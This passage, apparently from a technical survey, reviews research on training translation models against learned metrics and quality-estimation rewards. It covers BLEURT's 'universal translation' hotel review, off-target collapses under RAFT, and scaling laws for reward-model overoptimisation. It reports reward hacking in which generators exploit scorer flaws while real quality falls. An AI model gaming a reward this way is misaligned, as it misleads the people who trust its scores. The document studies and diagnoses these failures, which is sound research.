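| Russian | 26–19 | 22–22 | 25–18 |
| Japanese | 26–29 | 24–22 | 22–20 |

Only coverage improved for all three languages. The two-point lead in Japanese was one sentence out of 50. Over all three languages the coverage lead was 23% to 17%, or about nine sentences in 150, which could easily arise by chance. The BLEU-trained model's results are another reason for caution. It beat the original on adequacy by 26% to 16% overall, a wider lead than the BLEURT-trained model's 24% to 22%, and it beat the BLEURT-trained model directly on German coverage, by 25% to 20%. The workers did not have to know the source language and judged translations by comparing them with the reference, which is also BLEURT's only basis for scoring them.

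Shu and colleagues also looked at 40 translations whose BLEURT scores had risen sharply while their BLEU scores had fallen. They judged 25 to be better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. In one of the better ones, "modern scientific breakthroughs" had become "the latest scientific breakthroughs", where the reference has "recent". They concluded that training on BLEURT had not simply exploited the metric with unrealistic text, which seems right for these models. But in a sentence about a basketball player's new coach, the BLEURT score changed a lot when only the player's surname changed, even though the surname was wrong in both versions. They warned that rare words could produce unexpected scores.

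### Universal translations

Two years later, in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, researchers at Nanjing University and ByteDance instead used MRT to examine the metrics. MRT trains the generator to produce whatever the metric scores highest, so a long enough run shows what those outputs look like. If the reward rises while scores on every other metric collapse, the reward metric is probably at fault.

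The team used six metrics in turn as the reward: BLEU, BERTScore, BARTScore, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE. BERTScore matches words in the output to words in the reference by comparing BERT's representations of them. BARTScore uses the probability that the language model BART assigns to the text. BLEURT, COMET and UniTE are trained on human ratings. The team tested each metric on translation from English into German, Chinese and Finnish, and from each of these into English, and kept the checkpoint with the highest reward. With BLEURT as the reward, the scores changed as follows, where a fall of more than 100% means that a positive score became negative.

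| Direction | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | +15.0% | −100.0% | −435.0% |
| English–Chinese | +29.0% | −96.8% | −349.4% |
| English–Finnish | +2.2% | −51.2% | −8.0% |
| German–English | +0.4% | −1.3% | +2.6% |
| Chinese–English | +1.7% | −7.1% | +12.0% |
| Finnish–English | +0.3% | −3.7% | +1.0% |

For translation into English, BLEURT and COMET rose a little and BLEU fell a little, much as Shu and colleagues had found. Out of English, BLEURT made its largest gains, but translation failed altogether. The generator wrote the same garbled hotel review for 689 of the 3,003 English–German test sentences, and the same review with one letter capitalised for another 386. The review says, roughly, that the location of the hotel was basically excellent and the staff largely obliging, repeats this, and twice includes the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit" ("help-helpful"). Most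 scores on this version of BLEURT lie between 0 and 1, and the review gets 0.87 when the reference is "123", 0.90 when it is "a" and 0.83 when it is "May the sunshine always be with you." The researchers call this kind of text a *universal translation* because it scores well whatever the source or the reference.

BARTScore did even worse as a reward, lowering the other metrics in all six translation directions, though only slightly for Finnish–English. The generator's most common output from German was the word "Mallorca!" over and over. For another variant of BARTScore, the team found universal suffixes, strings that could follow a correct translation without lowering its score.

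The paper proposes a cause for each failure. The English–German training data contains many hotel reviews, so the generator already produced such sentences easily and they soon turned up during MRT. To explain why BLEURT overrates them, the researchers suggest only that its own training data had similar biases, and they did not test this. The English–Chinese run also collapsed, with training data from a different corpus, so hotel reviews are unlikely to be the full explanation. For BARTScore, the researchers blame the design, because a metric based on a language model's probabilities rewards text that is easy to generate, such as repetition.

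BLEURT does not use the source text, but that does not seem to explain the collapse. UniTE did not collapse when the team ran it without the source, and BARTScore did collapse in translation out of English, where the version used compares the output with the source.

They tried two repairs, both on English–German only. One mixed the MRT loss with ordinary supervised training on the human translation, much as Google had done in 2016 for stability. With 40% or 60% of the weight on MRT, the collapse disappeared, the learned metrics rose, and BLEU and BERTScore held steady. The other repair rewarded the generator with two metrics at once, and adding either BERTScore or COMET to BLEURT was enough to prevent the collapse. The team used entropy to measure the variety of the output. The collapsed model's entropy was 6.58, about what 96 equally common sentences would give. With either pair of metrics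 it was 11.55, the maximum for 3,003 sentences, which means that practically no two were alike. The repairs stopped the universal translations, but it is less certain that they made the translations better, because all the evidence comes from automatic metrics, and in the BLEURT–COMET pair one of the metrics that improved was part of the reward.

COMET and UniTE appeared robust in the test. Training on COMET raised BLEURT and UniTE scores in all six translation directions, although BLEU fell by between 3% and 15%. The researchers cautioned that their method finds a fault in a metric only if the other metrics do not share it, and they found that metrics built on the same language model, as COMET and UniTE are, tend to rise and fall together.

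The caution was justified, because at least the 2022 version of COMET also had a universal translation. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025), in *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, searched for one directly, without training a generator. They found a jumble of Japanese, Chinese and Czech fragments that averages 79.1 when used as the translation of every sentence in an English–Japanese test set. Real translations by M2M100, a small general-purpose translation model, averaged 71.4. The MRT runs had probably missed such text because no translation model would produce it by itself. Newer metrics have not solved the problem either, and Liu and colleagues were still collecting varied failures of MetricX in 2026.

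### Wrong numbers and names

A metric can also lead to errors without any collapse. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, did not change the translation model and used COMET only to choose among its outputs. For each sentence, they sampled 100 translations between English and German and kept the one that COMET rated most similar to the others. The chosen translations read well, but some had factual errors. One gave the year a musician left his band as 1980 instead of 1970, although most of the 100 candidates had the right year.

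A manual check of every apparent mismatch found that 4.4% of numbers were wrong when translations were chosen with BLEU and 4.6% with chrF++ (a variant of chrF). The share was 7.2% with the COMET model trained on direct assessment ratings and 16.6% with the one trained on MQM ratings. Training on MQM ratings, which are made by professionals, had evidently not made the metric more sensitive to errors in numbers.

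Amrhein and Sennrich made small changes to human translations and measured how far COMET's score fell. For German–English, replacing one digit of a number lowered the score by 0.024 points, while replacing one letter of an ordinary noun, which a reader would take for a typing error, lowered it by 0.270. Averaged over all the changes they tried, errors in numbers lowered the score by 0.037, errors in names by 0.068 and errors in nouns by 0.232. The order stayed the same when they used proper human references for the comparison.

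COMET penalised wrong numbers, but far too lightly. An earlier WMT test had missed the problem because it paired a correct translation with a copy in which only the numbers differed, so even a tiny penalty was enough to rank the correct version first. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, and a slightly smoother phrase can outweigh a wrong year.

Amrhein and Sennrich then retrained COMET with about 61,000 extra examples that contained deliberately wrong numbers and names and had their scores lowered. With the largest deduction, the metric selected fewer wrong numbers, but it still did worse than BLEU in both translation directions and penalised a single changed digit too little. They suspect that COMET's underlying language model represents different numbers in nearly the same way, and that fine-tuning may not be able to undo this.

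### Ranking well and having a sound maximum

The retrained COMET models stayed within 0.006 of the original on average in the standard test, the correlation of system scores with human ratings. A metric can become noticeably better or worse at something important without visibly changing the correlation that researchers use to choose metrics.

A learned metric can rank ordinary translations well and still give its highest score to nonsense, because its agreement with human raters is averaged over translations that real systems have produced. If someone altered a metric to give a perfect score to one absurd sentence that no system in the test had written, its agreement with the raters would not change, but that sentence would now have the highest score. Almost all possible strings are unrated. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10¹³⁵ strings of 30 tokens, while the collection of ratings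 that Kocmi and colleagues believed to be the largest yet covers 2.3 million sentences. Whether the ranking or the highest-scoring sentence matters depends on how far the process that uses the metric can move away from ordinary translations.

BLEURT itself shows the difference, in the same language direction in which training with it produced the hotel reviews. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) drew 1,000 English–German translations per sentence from an ordinary model and used BLEURT to choose among them. In human evaluation, the average MQM total fell from 2.030 for beam search to 1.571, a clear improvement, while BLEU dropped from 34.3 to 29.2. A newer version of BLEURT gave 1.661. Here the metric only ranked the output of an unaltered model, which would hardly ever translate a news sentence as praise for hotel staff. MRT lacks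 this safeguard because it changes the model itself.

In *Breeding Machine Translations*, Jon and Bojar (2023) searched for high-scoring translations without a translation model to constrain the changes. They took 40 machine translations of each of 150 Czech sentences and evolved them for 300 generations, swapping parts between candidates, inserting random English words and favouring the versions with the highest metric score. They compared two versions of COMET, one that uses a reference translation and one that does not. On the usual test, agreement with human ratings, Kocmi and colleagues had found versions of these two kinds nearly equal, with 83.4% for one and 83.2% for the other. When the search optimised the reference-based version, its score rose while that of another metric, UniTE, fell for 57 of the 150 sentences. When it optimised the version without a reference, this happened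 for 142. In one case, the score of the version without a reference rose as the search changed the correct translation "Model was killed by chef." into "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier".

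## Quality estimation as the reward, without reference translations, 2023–2024

BLEU, BLEURT and the reference-based versions of COMET need a human translation of every training sentence. Quality estimation (QE) scores translations without one, so it can make much more text usable for training. In *MBR and QE Finetuning*, Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023) had human translations of 30,426 English sentences for fine-tuning an English-to-German model, and of only 1,000 for English-to-Japanese. For QE, they took 200,000 English sentences from a web crawl.

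A reference translation shows which language the output should be in, roughly how long it should be, and which names and numbers belong in it. Learned metrics do not always use this information well, as the hotel reviews showed, but a QE model has only the source to compare the translation with. Both fixes that stopped the hotel reviews also relied on references.

Four groups trained translation systems directly on quality estimates in 2023 and early 2024. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how this can fail. The "human feedback" in the title is the ratings used to train the quality estimation models, and nobody rated translations while the translation system itself was being trained.

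### RAFT with eight candidates

He and colleagues first trained each generator on human translations, using 2 million sentence pairs for well-resourced languages and 200,000 for the others. Then they switched to RAFT. In each iteration, they drew 1,024 source sentences, and the generator produced eight translations of each. The QE model scored all eight, and they trained the generator on the highest-scoring one as if it were a human translation. The updated generator then produced the candidates for the next iteration.

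RAFT ignores the gaps between scores. A wildly overrated candidate has no more influence than a slightly overrated one, but either can displace a correct translation and become the only training example for its sentence. In one case from Chinese–English, the QE model ranked the correct translation last of three:

| Output | Fault | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:" | none | 2.84 |
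| The same heading, followed by five invented rules for responsible drinking | too long | 5.60 |
| "So trinkt man Red-Label-Whisky:" | in German | 4.58 |

If all three had been among the eight candidates, RAFT would have trained the generator to add the list. The German output is a reasonable translation of the heading, and the QE model's input doesn't specify that the user wanted English. Researchers use the term *off-target* for output in the wrong language, including untranslated copies of the source. Such errors were uncommon early in training but could surge later, because each overrated output helps train the generator that produces the next candidates.

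To see how common the problem was, He and colleagues ran RAFT with 12 combinations of QE model, generator and language pairs. The three QE models were COMET-QE-DA, trained on direct assessment ratings; COMET-QE-MQM, the same model fine-tuned on MQM ratings; and UniTE-MUP, used without references. The two generators, both from Meta, were LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model trained mostly on English, and NLLB-200-1.3B, a translation model for 200 languages. Each run trained a generator on either English–German and English–Chinese or English–Ukrainian and Ukrainian–Czech, in both directions at once.

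The table gives average BLEURT scores on the test sets. The first figure in each pair comes from plain RAFT, and the second comes from a repaired version described below.

| Generator and languages | Before RAFT | COMET-QE-DA | COMET-QE-MQM | UniTE-MUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, high-resource | 67.6 | 69.7 / 70.3 | 70.5 / 70.9 | 69.4 / 70.1 |
| NLLB, high-resource | 61.2 | 61.7 / 63.1 | 68.9 / 69.4 | 61.0 / 60.5 |
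| LLaMA, low-resource | 58.6 | 69.6 / 69.5 | 61.5 / 64.8 | 68.6 / 69.0 |
| NLLB, low-resource | 59.4 | 41.4 / 65.9 | 51.9 / 65.6 | 39.4 / 65.8 |

Plain RAFT raised BLEURT in eight of the 12 combinations, in one case by 11 points. It lowered BLEURT slightly in one and severely in three, all with NLLB on the low-resource languages. The test scores understate how often overoptimisation occurred, because the team used the development data to choose a checkpoint from each run. With COMET-QE-DA as the reward, BLEURT on the development data fell in three of the four settings while the reward rose. In two of these, BLEURT rose before it fell, so there was a good checkpoint to choose. In the worst setting, BLEURT fell from the start.

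All four losses on the test sets came from NLLB. The NLLB runs had twice as many iterations as the LLaMA runs and ten times the learning rate, so those generators may have moved further from where they began, and the losses do not show that NLLB is the more fragile model.

### A collapse that COMET missed

NLLB was trained on the low-resource languages with COMET-QE-DA as the reward. The main results include a collapse in which reference-based COMET rose. The UniTE-MUP run, reported in an appendix, was slightly worse.

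| Direction | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Ukrainian | 83.1 → 85.2 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| Ukrainian–English | 71.1 → 64.7 | 62.7 → 33.2 | 45.3 → 10.2 |
| Ukrainian–Czech | 73.2 → 70.5 | 61.5 → 29.7 | 36.6 → 10.2 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 57.3 → 73.8 | 43.4 → 30.1 | 25.7 → 10.3 |
| **Average** | 71.2 → 73.6 | 59.4 → 41.4 | 39.5 → 20.7 |

When He and colleagues read the outputs, they found severe off-target errors. English–Ukrainian was not affected and even improved. For Czech–Ukrainian, COMET rose by 16.5 points while the other two scores fell steeply. This direction accounts for most of the 2.4-point rise in average COMET, which a researcher using COMET alone would have reported as a gain.

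COMET also failed to detect translations in the wrong language, even though it had references in the right one. He et al. suspect that it shares the weakness of COMET-QE, which has a similar design. This would happen if the encoder places sentences with the same meaning close together, whatever their language. chrF avoids the problem because a sentence in the wrong language usually shares few character sequences with the reference. Some later work therefore put a word- or character-matching score back into the reward. For example, *PEGRL* (2026) adds chrF++ to CometKiwi, so it needs references again.

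### Checking length and language

The fix, called RAFT+, applies two checks before the QE score. The first rejects an output if the ratio of its token count to the source's is outside a permitted range. The second rejects an output if an off-the-shelf language detector classifies it as a language other than the target. A rejected output gets a reward of minus infinity, so RAFT will not choose it over any candidate that passes.

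He and colleagues set the length check's range separately for each language pair, so that it covered the most frequent 50% of the length ratios in the human translations. If that means half of the sentence pairs, then half of the human translations would fail the check too. The check would then catch runaway lists and also steer the generator towards translations of typical length.

With the checks, the collapsed run ended with a COMET score of 79.3 and a BLEURT score of 65.9 instead of 41.4. The checks also prevented the other two collapses. They improved the BLEURT score in ten of the 12 combinations. One exception was a negligible loss of 0.1 points. In the other, NLLB on the high-resource languages with UniTE-MUP, the BLEURT score finished below its starting point with or without the checks. He and colleagues suspect that this reward gave high scores to some other kind of error.

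In the four settings with COMET-QE-DA, the checks also made the reward grow much more slowly than under plain RAFT, while BLEURT rose steadily. In one of these settings, the reward fell as BLEURT rose. Much of the reward's fast growth under plain RAFT had evidently come from outputs that the checks rejected.

When He and colleagues tried minimum risk training (MRT) with a QE reward, the reward rose and quality fell, and adding a penalty for the same two kinds of error did not make training stable. MRT may be more exposed to errors in the scorer because it learns from all eight candidates and uses their scores as weights, but the team did not investigate this.

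### What professional translators preferred

Because COMET had proved unreliable, He and colleagues asked professional translators to compare the LLaMA model before RAFT with the one trained by RAFT+. For each sentence in the English–Chinese and Chinese–English test sets, the translators saw the source and both outputs and could call a tie. They judged the RAFT+ output at least as good for 92.5% of the English–Chinese sentences and 87.3% of the Chinese–English ones.

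So training made a translation worse in only 7.5% and 12.7% of cases, but these figures are weaker evidence of how often it helped. On English–Chinese, the RAFT+ models' BLEURT scores were within 0.7 points of the original model's, so ties may make up a large part of the 92.5%. The translators also did not compare RAFT+ with plain RAFT, and LLaMA had not collapsed on these languages. Their judgments therefore support QE as a reward for this model, but the evidence that the two checks fix a collapse comes entirely from automatic scores.

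He and colleagues name several limits of their method. Neither check detects a hallucination of the right length in the right language. Language detectors are unreliable for languages with very little text, where a QE reward would be most useful because references are scarce. The QE models were also trained on much the same WMT ratings as the metrics used for evaluation, so training against a QE model may inflate those metrics' scores. The team gave this problem, a form of metric interference, as its reason for hiring translators.

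The gains were also uneven. With COMET-QE-MQM as the reward, plain RAFT raised NLLB's BLEURT score from 52.5 to 71.3 for German–English but lowered it from 74.8 to 73.4 for English–German. He et al. suggest that the generator's capacity goes where reward is easiest to gain. This explanation fits RAFT poorly, because RAFT keeps one translation per sentence regardless of its score. A simpler explanation is that the directions that started with lower scores had more room to improve.

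### Where the improvement comes from

An experiment with LLaMA on the low-resource languages suggests that the generator had already learned what it needed to translate them better. RAFT+, using about 10,000 source sentences without translations, did markedly better than continued ordinary training on up to 3 million additional sentence pairs. He and colleagues had removed pairs with abnormal lengths or the wrong language, but adding more pairs still did not reliably help. The pairs came from automatic matching of Wikipedia sentences, so they were probably of low quality, and carefully made translations would have been a harder test. Still, RAFT+ trained only on the generator's own translations, so it could select good ones that the generator sometimes produced but could not supply a word missing from all eight candidates.

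Stronger generators gained more from RAFT+, as expected. Among NLLB models with 600 million, 1.3 billion and 3.3 billion parameters, the improvement grew with size. A model with the same architecture as the smallest NLLB model, but trained from scratch on 80 million sentence pairs, did not benefit. More variety among the candidates helped only up to a point. Extra candidates brought smaller and smaller gains, and raising the sampling temperature too far made the results worse.

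Finkelstein and colleagues isolated the effect of selection more directly. They sampled 256 translations of each sentence, kept the one that a reference-free version of MetricX scored highest, and fine-tuned the generator on the result. Unlike RAFT, this method samples and selects only once, so the generator produces no new candidates after learning the scorer's mistakes. As a control, they fine-tuned the generator on its ordinary beam search output, without a QE model. For English–German, the control lowered COMET from 57.79 to 57.08, while QE selection on the same sentences raised it to 59.63. In the dispute over BLEU rewards, by contrast, a constant reward had sometimes done as well as an informative one.

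Fine-tuning on human translations of those sentences scored higher, at 60.95. QE selection reached 60.49 when it could choose from the 200,000 sentences from the web. For Japanese, which had only 1,000 references, QE selection scored 53.73, compared with 50.96 for fine-tuning on the references. These are COMET scores, which are fairer here than MetricX scores because MetricX was used to select the training data and so, as the team warned, cannot give an unbiased evaluation of the result.

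Nine professional translators then marked errors in the English–German output of five systems, with lower MQM totals being better.

| System | MQM total |
|---|---|
| Original model | 1.422 |
| Original model, with a QE model choosing among its outputs | 1.289 |
| Fine-tuned on references | 1.183 |
| Fine-tuned on references, then on its own QE-selected output | 1.099 |
| Fine-tuned on references, then on QE-selected output of PaLM 2, a larger Google model | 1.085 |

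The second stage, which trained on the model's own output, lowered the total error score by 0.084, or one fewer minor error in every twelve sentences. COMET had risen by only 0.16 points, which was not statistically significant. Both QE-trained systems in the human evaluation had already learned from references, so the evaluation shows that QE selection can improve a system trained on human translations. The evidence on whether it can replace those translations comes only from the COMET scores.

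### When the reward kept rising and human ratings did not

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, used a similar reward but repeated the selection. Their method alternates two steps. In the *Grow* step, the generator produces many translations and the reference-free MetricX scores them. In the *Improve* step, the generator trains repeatedly on the translations that score above a threshold, which rises each time. Reusing the same translations throughout this step saves computation. The team also kept the original human translations in the training data to keep the generator from drifting too far, which partly makes up for the lack of reference translations in a QE reward.

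The average reward on German–English TED talks started at 70.9 out of 100. ReST raised it to 77.8 with one Grow step and four Improve steps, then to 83.1 with a second Grow step and three Improve steps. PPO reached only 71.6, and its BLEU score fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change. Gulcehre and colleagues took the drop as a sign of reward hacking.

The team then asked people to score translations from 0 to 6. Every version of ReST beat the supervised model, but human ratings were highest after a single Grow step, although the reward kept rising with more. Gulcehre and colleagues believe that MetricX became less accurate as the generator moved away from the model it started from, and they propose collecting fresh human ratings between Grow steps.

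In another test, they sampled 200 translations per sentence from a trained generator and kept the one MetricX scored highest. The chosen translations reached the highest possible reward, above that of the human references. Once outputs reach the top of the scale, their scores no longer distinguish better translations from worse ones, so more selection with the same scorer cannot help.

### Filter, reward or reranker

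A QE model can also clean the training data or choose among a finished model's outputs. *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) compared all three uses of COMET-QE. For filtering, the team scored the human translations in large web collections and kept the 500,000 highest-scoring of 4.5 million English–German pairs and the 300,000 highest-scoring of more than 40 million English–French pairs. For the reward, they used COMET-QE to score the generator's output during PPO. For reranking, they generated 100 translations of each test sentence and chose the one with the highest score.

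Filtering alone raised BLEU from 35.04 to 35.45 for German and from 31.49 to 35.62 for French, with BLEURT gains of 1.2 and 1.9 points. It also affected the results of reinforcement learning. On the unfiltered German data, training with the QE reward lowered BLEU from 35.04 to 34.21. The experiments in the next table start from the models trained on filtered data.

| Use of COMET-QE after filtering | German: BLEU | COMET-QE | BLEURT | French: BLEU | COMET-QE | BLEURT |
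|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.45 | 42.0 | 75.9 | 35.62 | 13.5 | 68.1 |
| Reward | 35.96 | 44.7 | 75.9 | 36.25 | 17.7 | 68.1 |
| Reranker | 31.46 | 53.8 | 75.9 | 29.99 | 39.1 | 66.2 |
| Reward and reranker | 32.73 | 53.2 | 76.3 | 32.61 | 36.1 | 67.6 |

Reranking raised COMET-QE far more than reinforcement learning did, but BLEU fell by 4 to 6 points. Ramos and colleagues call this a potential overfitting effect. It suggests that choosing among an unaltered model's outputs is not always safer than training on the metric. Reranking optimized COMET-QE harder because it chose from 100 candidates, while this PPO run learned from beam search output, which varied little.

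Ramos and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning consistently improves translation, but their BLEURT scores give this less support. BLEURT did not change in either task above, and on two smaller sets of TED talks it fell slightly, from 74.8 to 74.7 for German and from 73.3 to 72.9 for French, while BLEU rose by 1.8 and 3.1 points. BLEURT was the only learned metric in the comparison outside the COMET family. Without human evaluation, it is unclear whether readers would have noticed any benefit from the reward. The benefit of filtering is clearer, since both BLEU and BLEURT rose in both languages.

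Translation is faster when the metric is used as a reward than when it is used for reranking. With COMET as the scorer, reinforcement learning on the German data took 288 minutes, but it only had to be done once. The trained model then translated the 2,999 test sentences in 5 minutes, compared with 183 minutes for reranking.

### Preference pairs chosen by a QE model

Training can also use the QE model as a judge that only says which of two translations is better. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that researchers first developed for chatbots, trains on pairs of a preferred output y₊ and a rejected one y₋. Its loss compares the generator π with π₀, a frozen copy from before training:

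loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y₊ | x) ÷ π₀(y₊ | x)) − log(π(y₋ | x) ÷ π₀(y₋ | x)) ] )

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the preferred translation while halving that of the rejected one. The bracket is then the logarithm of 4, or 1.39, σ gives 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.41. As the gap widens, the loss falls more slowly, and a larger β makes this happen sooner. Unlike RAFT, DPO learns from the rejected translation as well as the preferred one.

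*Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2023) had formed preference pairs by comparing each candidate with all the others, which is slow. In *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2024) scored each candidate once with CometKiwi. They used a fairly small NVIDIA model that translates from English into 30 languages. They took 8,000 English sentences, assigned each to one of five target languages, and generated 65 translations of each. They used the highest-scoring translation as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from those that scored at least 0.005 lower, a margin meant to offset some of the noise in CometKiwi's scores. They repeated the procedure for five rounds, each with new sentences and new translations from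 the updated model. The same team presented the method at WMT in 2025. *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data* (2025) also used CometKiwi to build data for DPO.

On one of two standard test collections, average BLEURT rose from 0.761 to 0.779 and BLEU from 34.2 to 35.3. BLEURT, COMET and CometKiwi rose for all 30 languages, and BLEU rose for all but Hindi. The gains were no smaller in the 25 languages that the preference pairs had left out. In Latvian, for example, the model went from occasionally to almost always respelling foreign names in the Latvian way, as in "Džordžs Klūnijs" for George Clooney. It could not have learned Latvian spelling from the preference pairs, which covered only Chinese, German, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Uhlig and colleagues think that the model had already learned both ways of writing names, and that favouring features of good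 translation in five languages made related features more likely in the rest.

To test this, professional translators marked errors in 100 sentences each for Japanese and Lithuanian, which were not in the preference pairs and are not closely related to any language that was.

| Language | MQM total before | MQM total after | Major errors per sentence before | Major errors per sentence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
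| Japanese | 6.256 | 5.223 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Lithuanian | 6.402 | 5.030 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Both improvements in the total were statistically significant. This is the strongest human evidence from the period for tuning a generator on QE without references, because the translators judged languages in which CometKiwi had scored no translations during training. If the generator had only learned to exploit CometKiwi's mistakes in Hindi, for example, there would be little reason for its Japanese translations to improve. However, the generator was weak, making about one major error per sentence, and a stronger one has fewer such errors to remove.

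Uhlig and colleagues reported no collapse, although they did not use length or language checks. Their loss uses the frozen copy, which plain RAFT does not, and their learning rate was a twentieth of the one He and colleagues used for NLLB. Either difference could explain the lack of collapse, or CometKiwi may have been a more reliable scorer than the older QE models. They did not try any other scorer.

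They also measured how well a second, larger English–German model still predicted its original training data. Its perplexity, roughly the number of words it is choosing between at each step, rose from 7.2 to 9.4. Uhlig and colleagues argue that moving away from this data is desirable because much of it is poor. They cite a manual audit in which 15% of the sentence pairs in one large web collection, and 32% in another, did not match in meaning. However, a model that was learning to write nonsense would also predict its old training data less well. Perplexity can therefore show how far the model has moved from its starting point, but the translations must be judged separately to tell whether they improved.

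## Why a rising score can mean falling quality

In the RAFT runs of He and colleagues, translations in the wrong language could surge late in training. Selecting outputs by score can produce such a surge. Suppose 1% of a generator's outputs are faulty and the scorer ranks them above all the others. If training samples eight outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, it keeps a faulty output whenever at least one of the eight is faulty. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%.

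Suppose the generator learns to reproduce the kept outputs in exactly those proportions, and the step repeats. The chance that all eight outputs are sound falls to 52.6% in the second round and 0.6% in the third. To estimate the effect on quality, assume that the quality of sound outputs is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that the scorer ranks sound outputs perfectly, and that a faulty output has a quality of −5.

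| Rounds of selection | Share faulty | Average quality of sound outputs | Average quality of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 1.42 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 47% | 2.34 | −1.14 |
| 3 | 99% | 3.04 | −4.95 |

The score rises in every round. After the first round the translations are also better on average, although the fault is nearly eight times as common as before. A rarer fault only delays the collapse. If the fault starts in one output in 10,000, it reaches 5% after three rounds, 34% after four and 96% after five.

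The example assumes that the fault is equally likely for every source, that the scorer always ranks it first and that the generator learns perfectly. Real training is slower, because each RAFT iteration covered only about a thousand source sentences and the generator learns only partially from one pass over them. But a generator that learns to write German for some sentences may start doing so for others, which would make the fault spread faster.

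### How far selection moves the generator

KL divergence can also measure the effect of selection. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*. The usual formula for keeping the best of n samples is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula above, let u be the share of the generator's outputs that score below a given output. For an ordinary sample, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the formula is the average logarithm of that density. Best-of-eight gives 2.08 − 0.875, or about 1.20 nats. Best-of-100, which Ramos and colleagues used for reranking, gives 3.62 nats. Three perfect rounds of best-of-eight are equivalent to best-of-512, which gives 5.24 nats.

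Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula gives an upper bound on the distance, not the exact distance as many papers had stated. If a generator has only two equally likely outputs, the distance never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, no matter how many samples are drawn. The formula is nearly exact when samples rarely repeat. For best-of-eight, the error is at most 112 times the probability of the most likely output. A translation model may put much of its probability on one version of a short sentence, in which case the formula's best-of-eight value of 1.20 nats is too high.

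The same arithmetic shows how a KL penalty can limit the spreading fault. Suppose all sound outputs earn the same reward and faulty ones earn a fixed bonus on top. At the optimum of the penalised objective, more than half of all outputs are faulty once the bonus exceeds 4.6β, where β is the weight of the penalty. A larger β holds back the fault, but also any improvement that raises the reward by less than this threshold.

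### The gold-model experiment

Collecting enough human ratings to measure true quality at many distances would be too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used this "gold" model to label the better output in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised a generator against each proxy, by best-of-n or PPO, and recorded both the gold and proxy scores. The tasks were general instructions to a language model, not translation in particular.

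The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·ln d)

Here, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast that improvement wears off. If a were 1 and b were 0.25, best-of-n would reach its highest gain at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 150 samples. The gain would fall back to zero by 16 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction up to n = 60,000.

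Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

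At any given distance from the starting generator, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, as stopping early would have done. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

This experiment leaves out one source of error. The gold model is itself an imperfect copy of human judgment, so a mistake it shares with the proxies looks like true quality. If people judged the outputs instead, measured quality could start to fall sooner.

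### Later tests of the curves

Later work supports the rise and fall in quality more strongly than it supports the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. But a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well.

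Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added what Gao and colleagues could not pin down, the effect of the amount of data. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes ln M, moving further brings no more gain and risks overoptimisation. Data helps slowly: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln M by only 40%. The team tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, but plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the data barely separate the two. They selected among a fixed model's outputs and did not train a generator.

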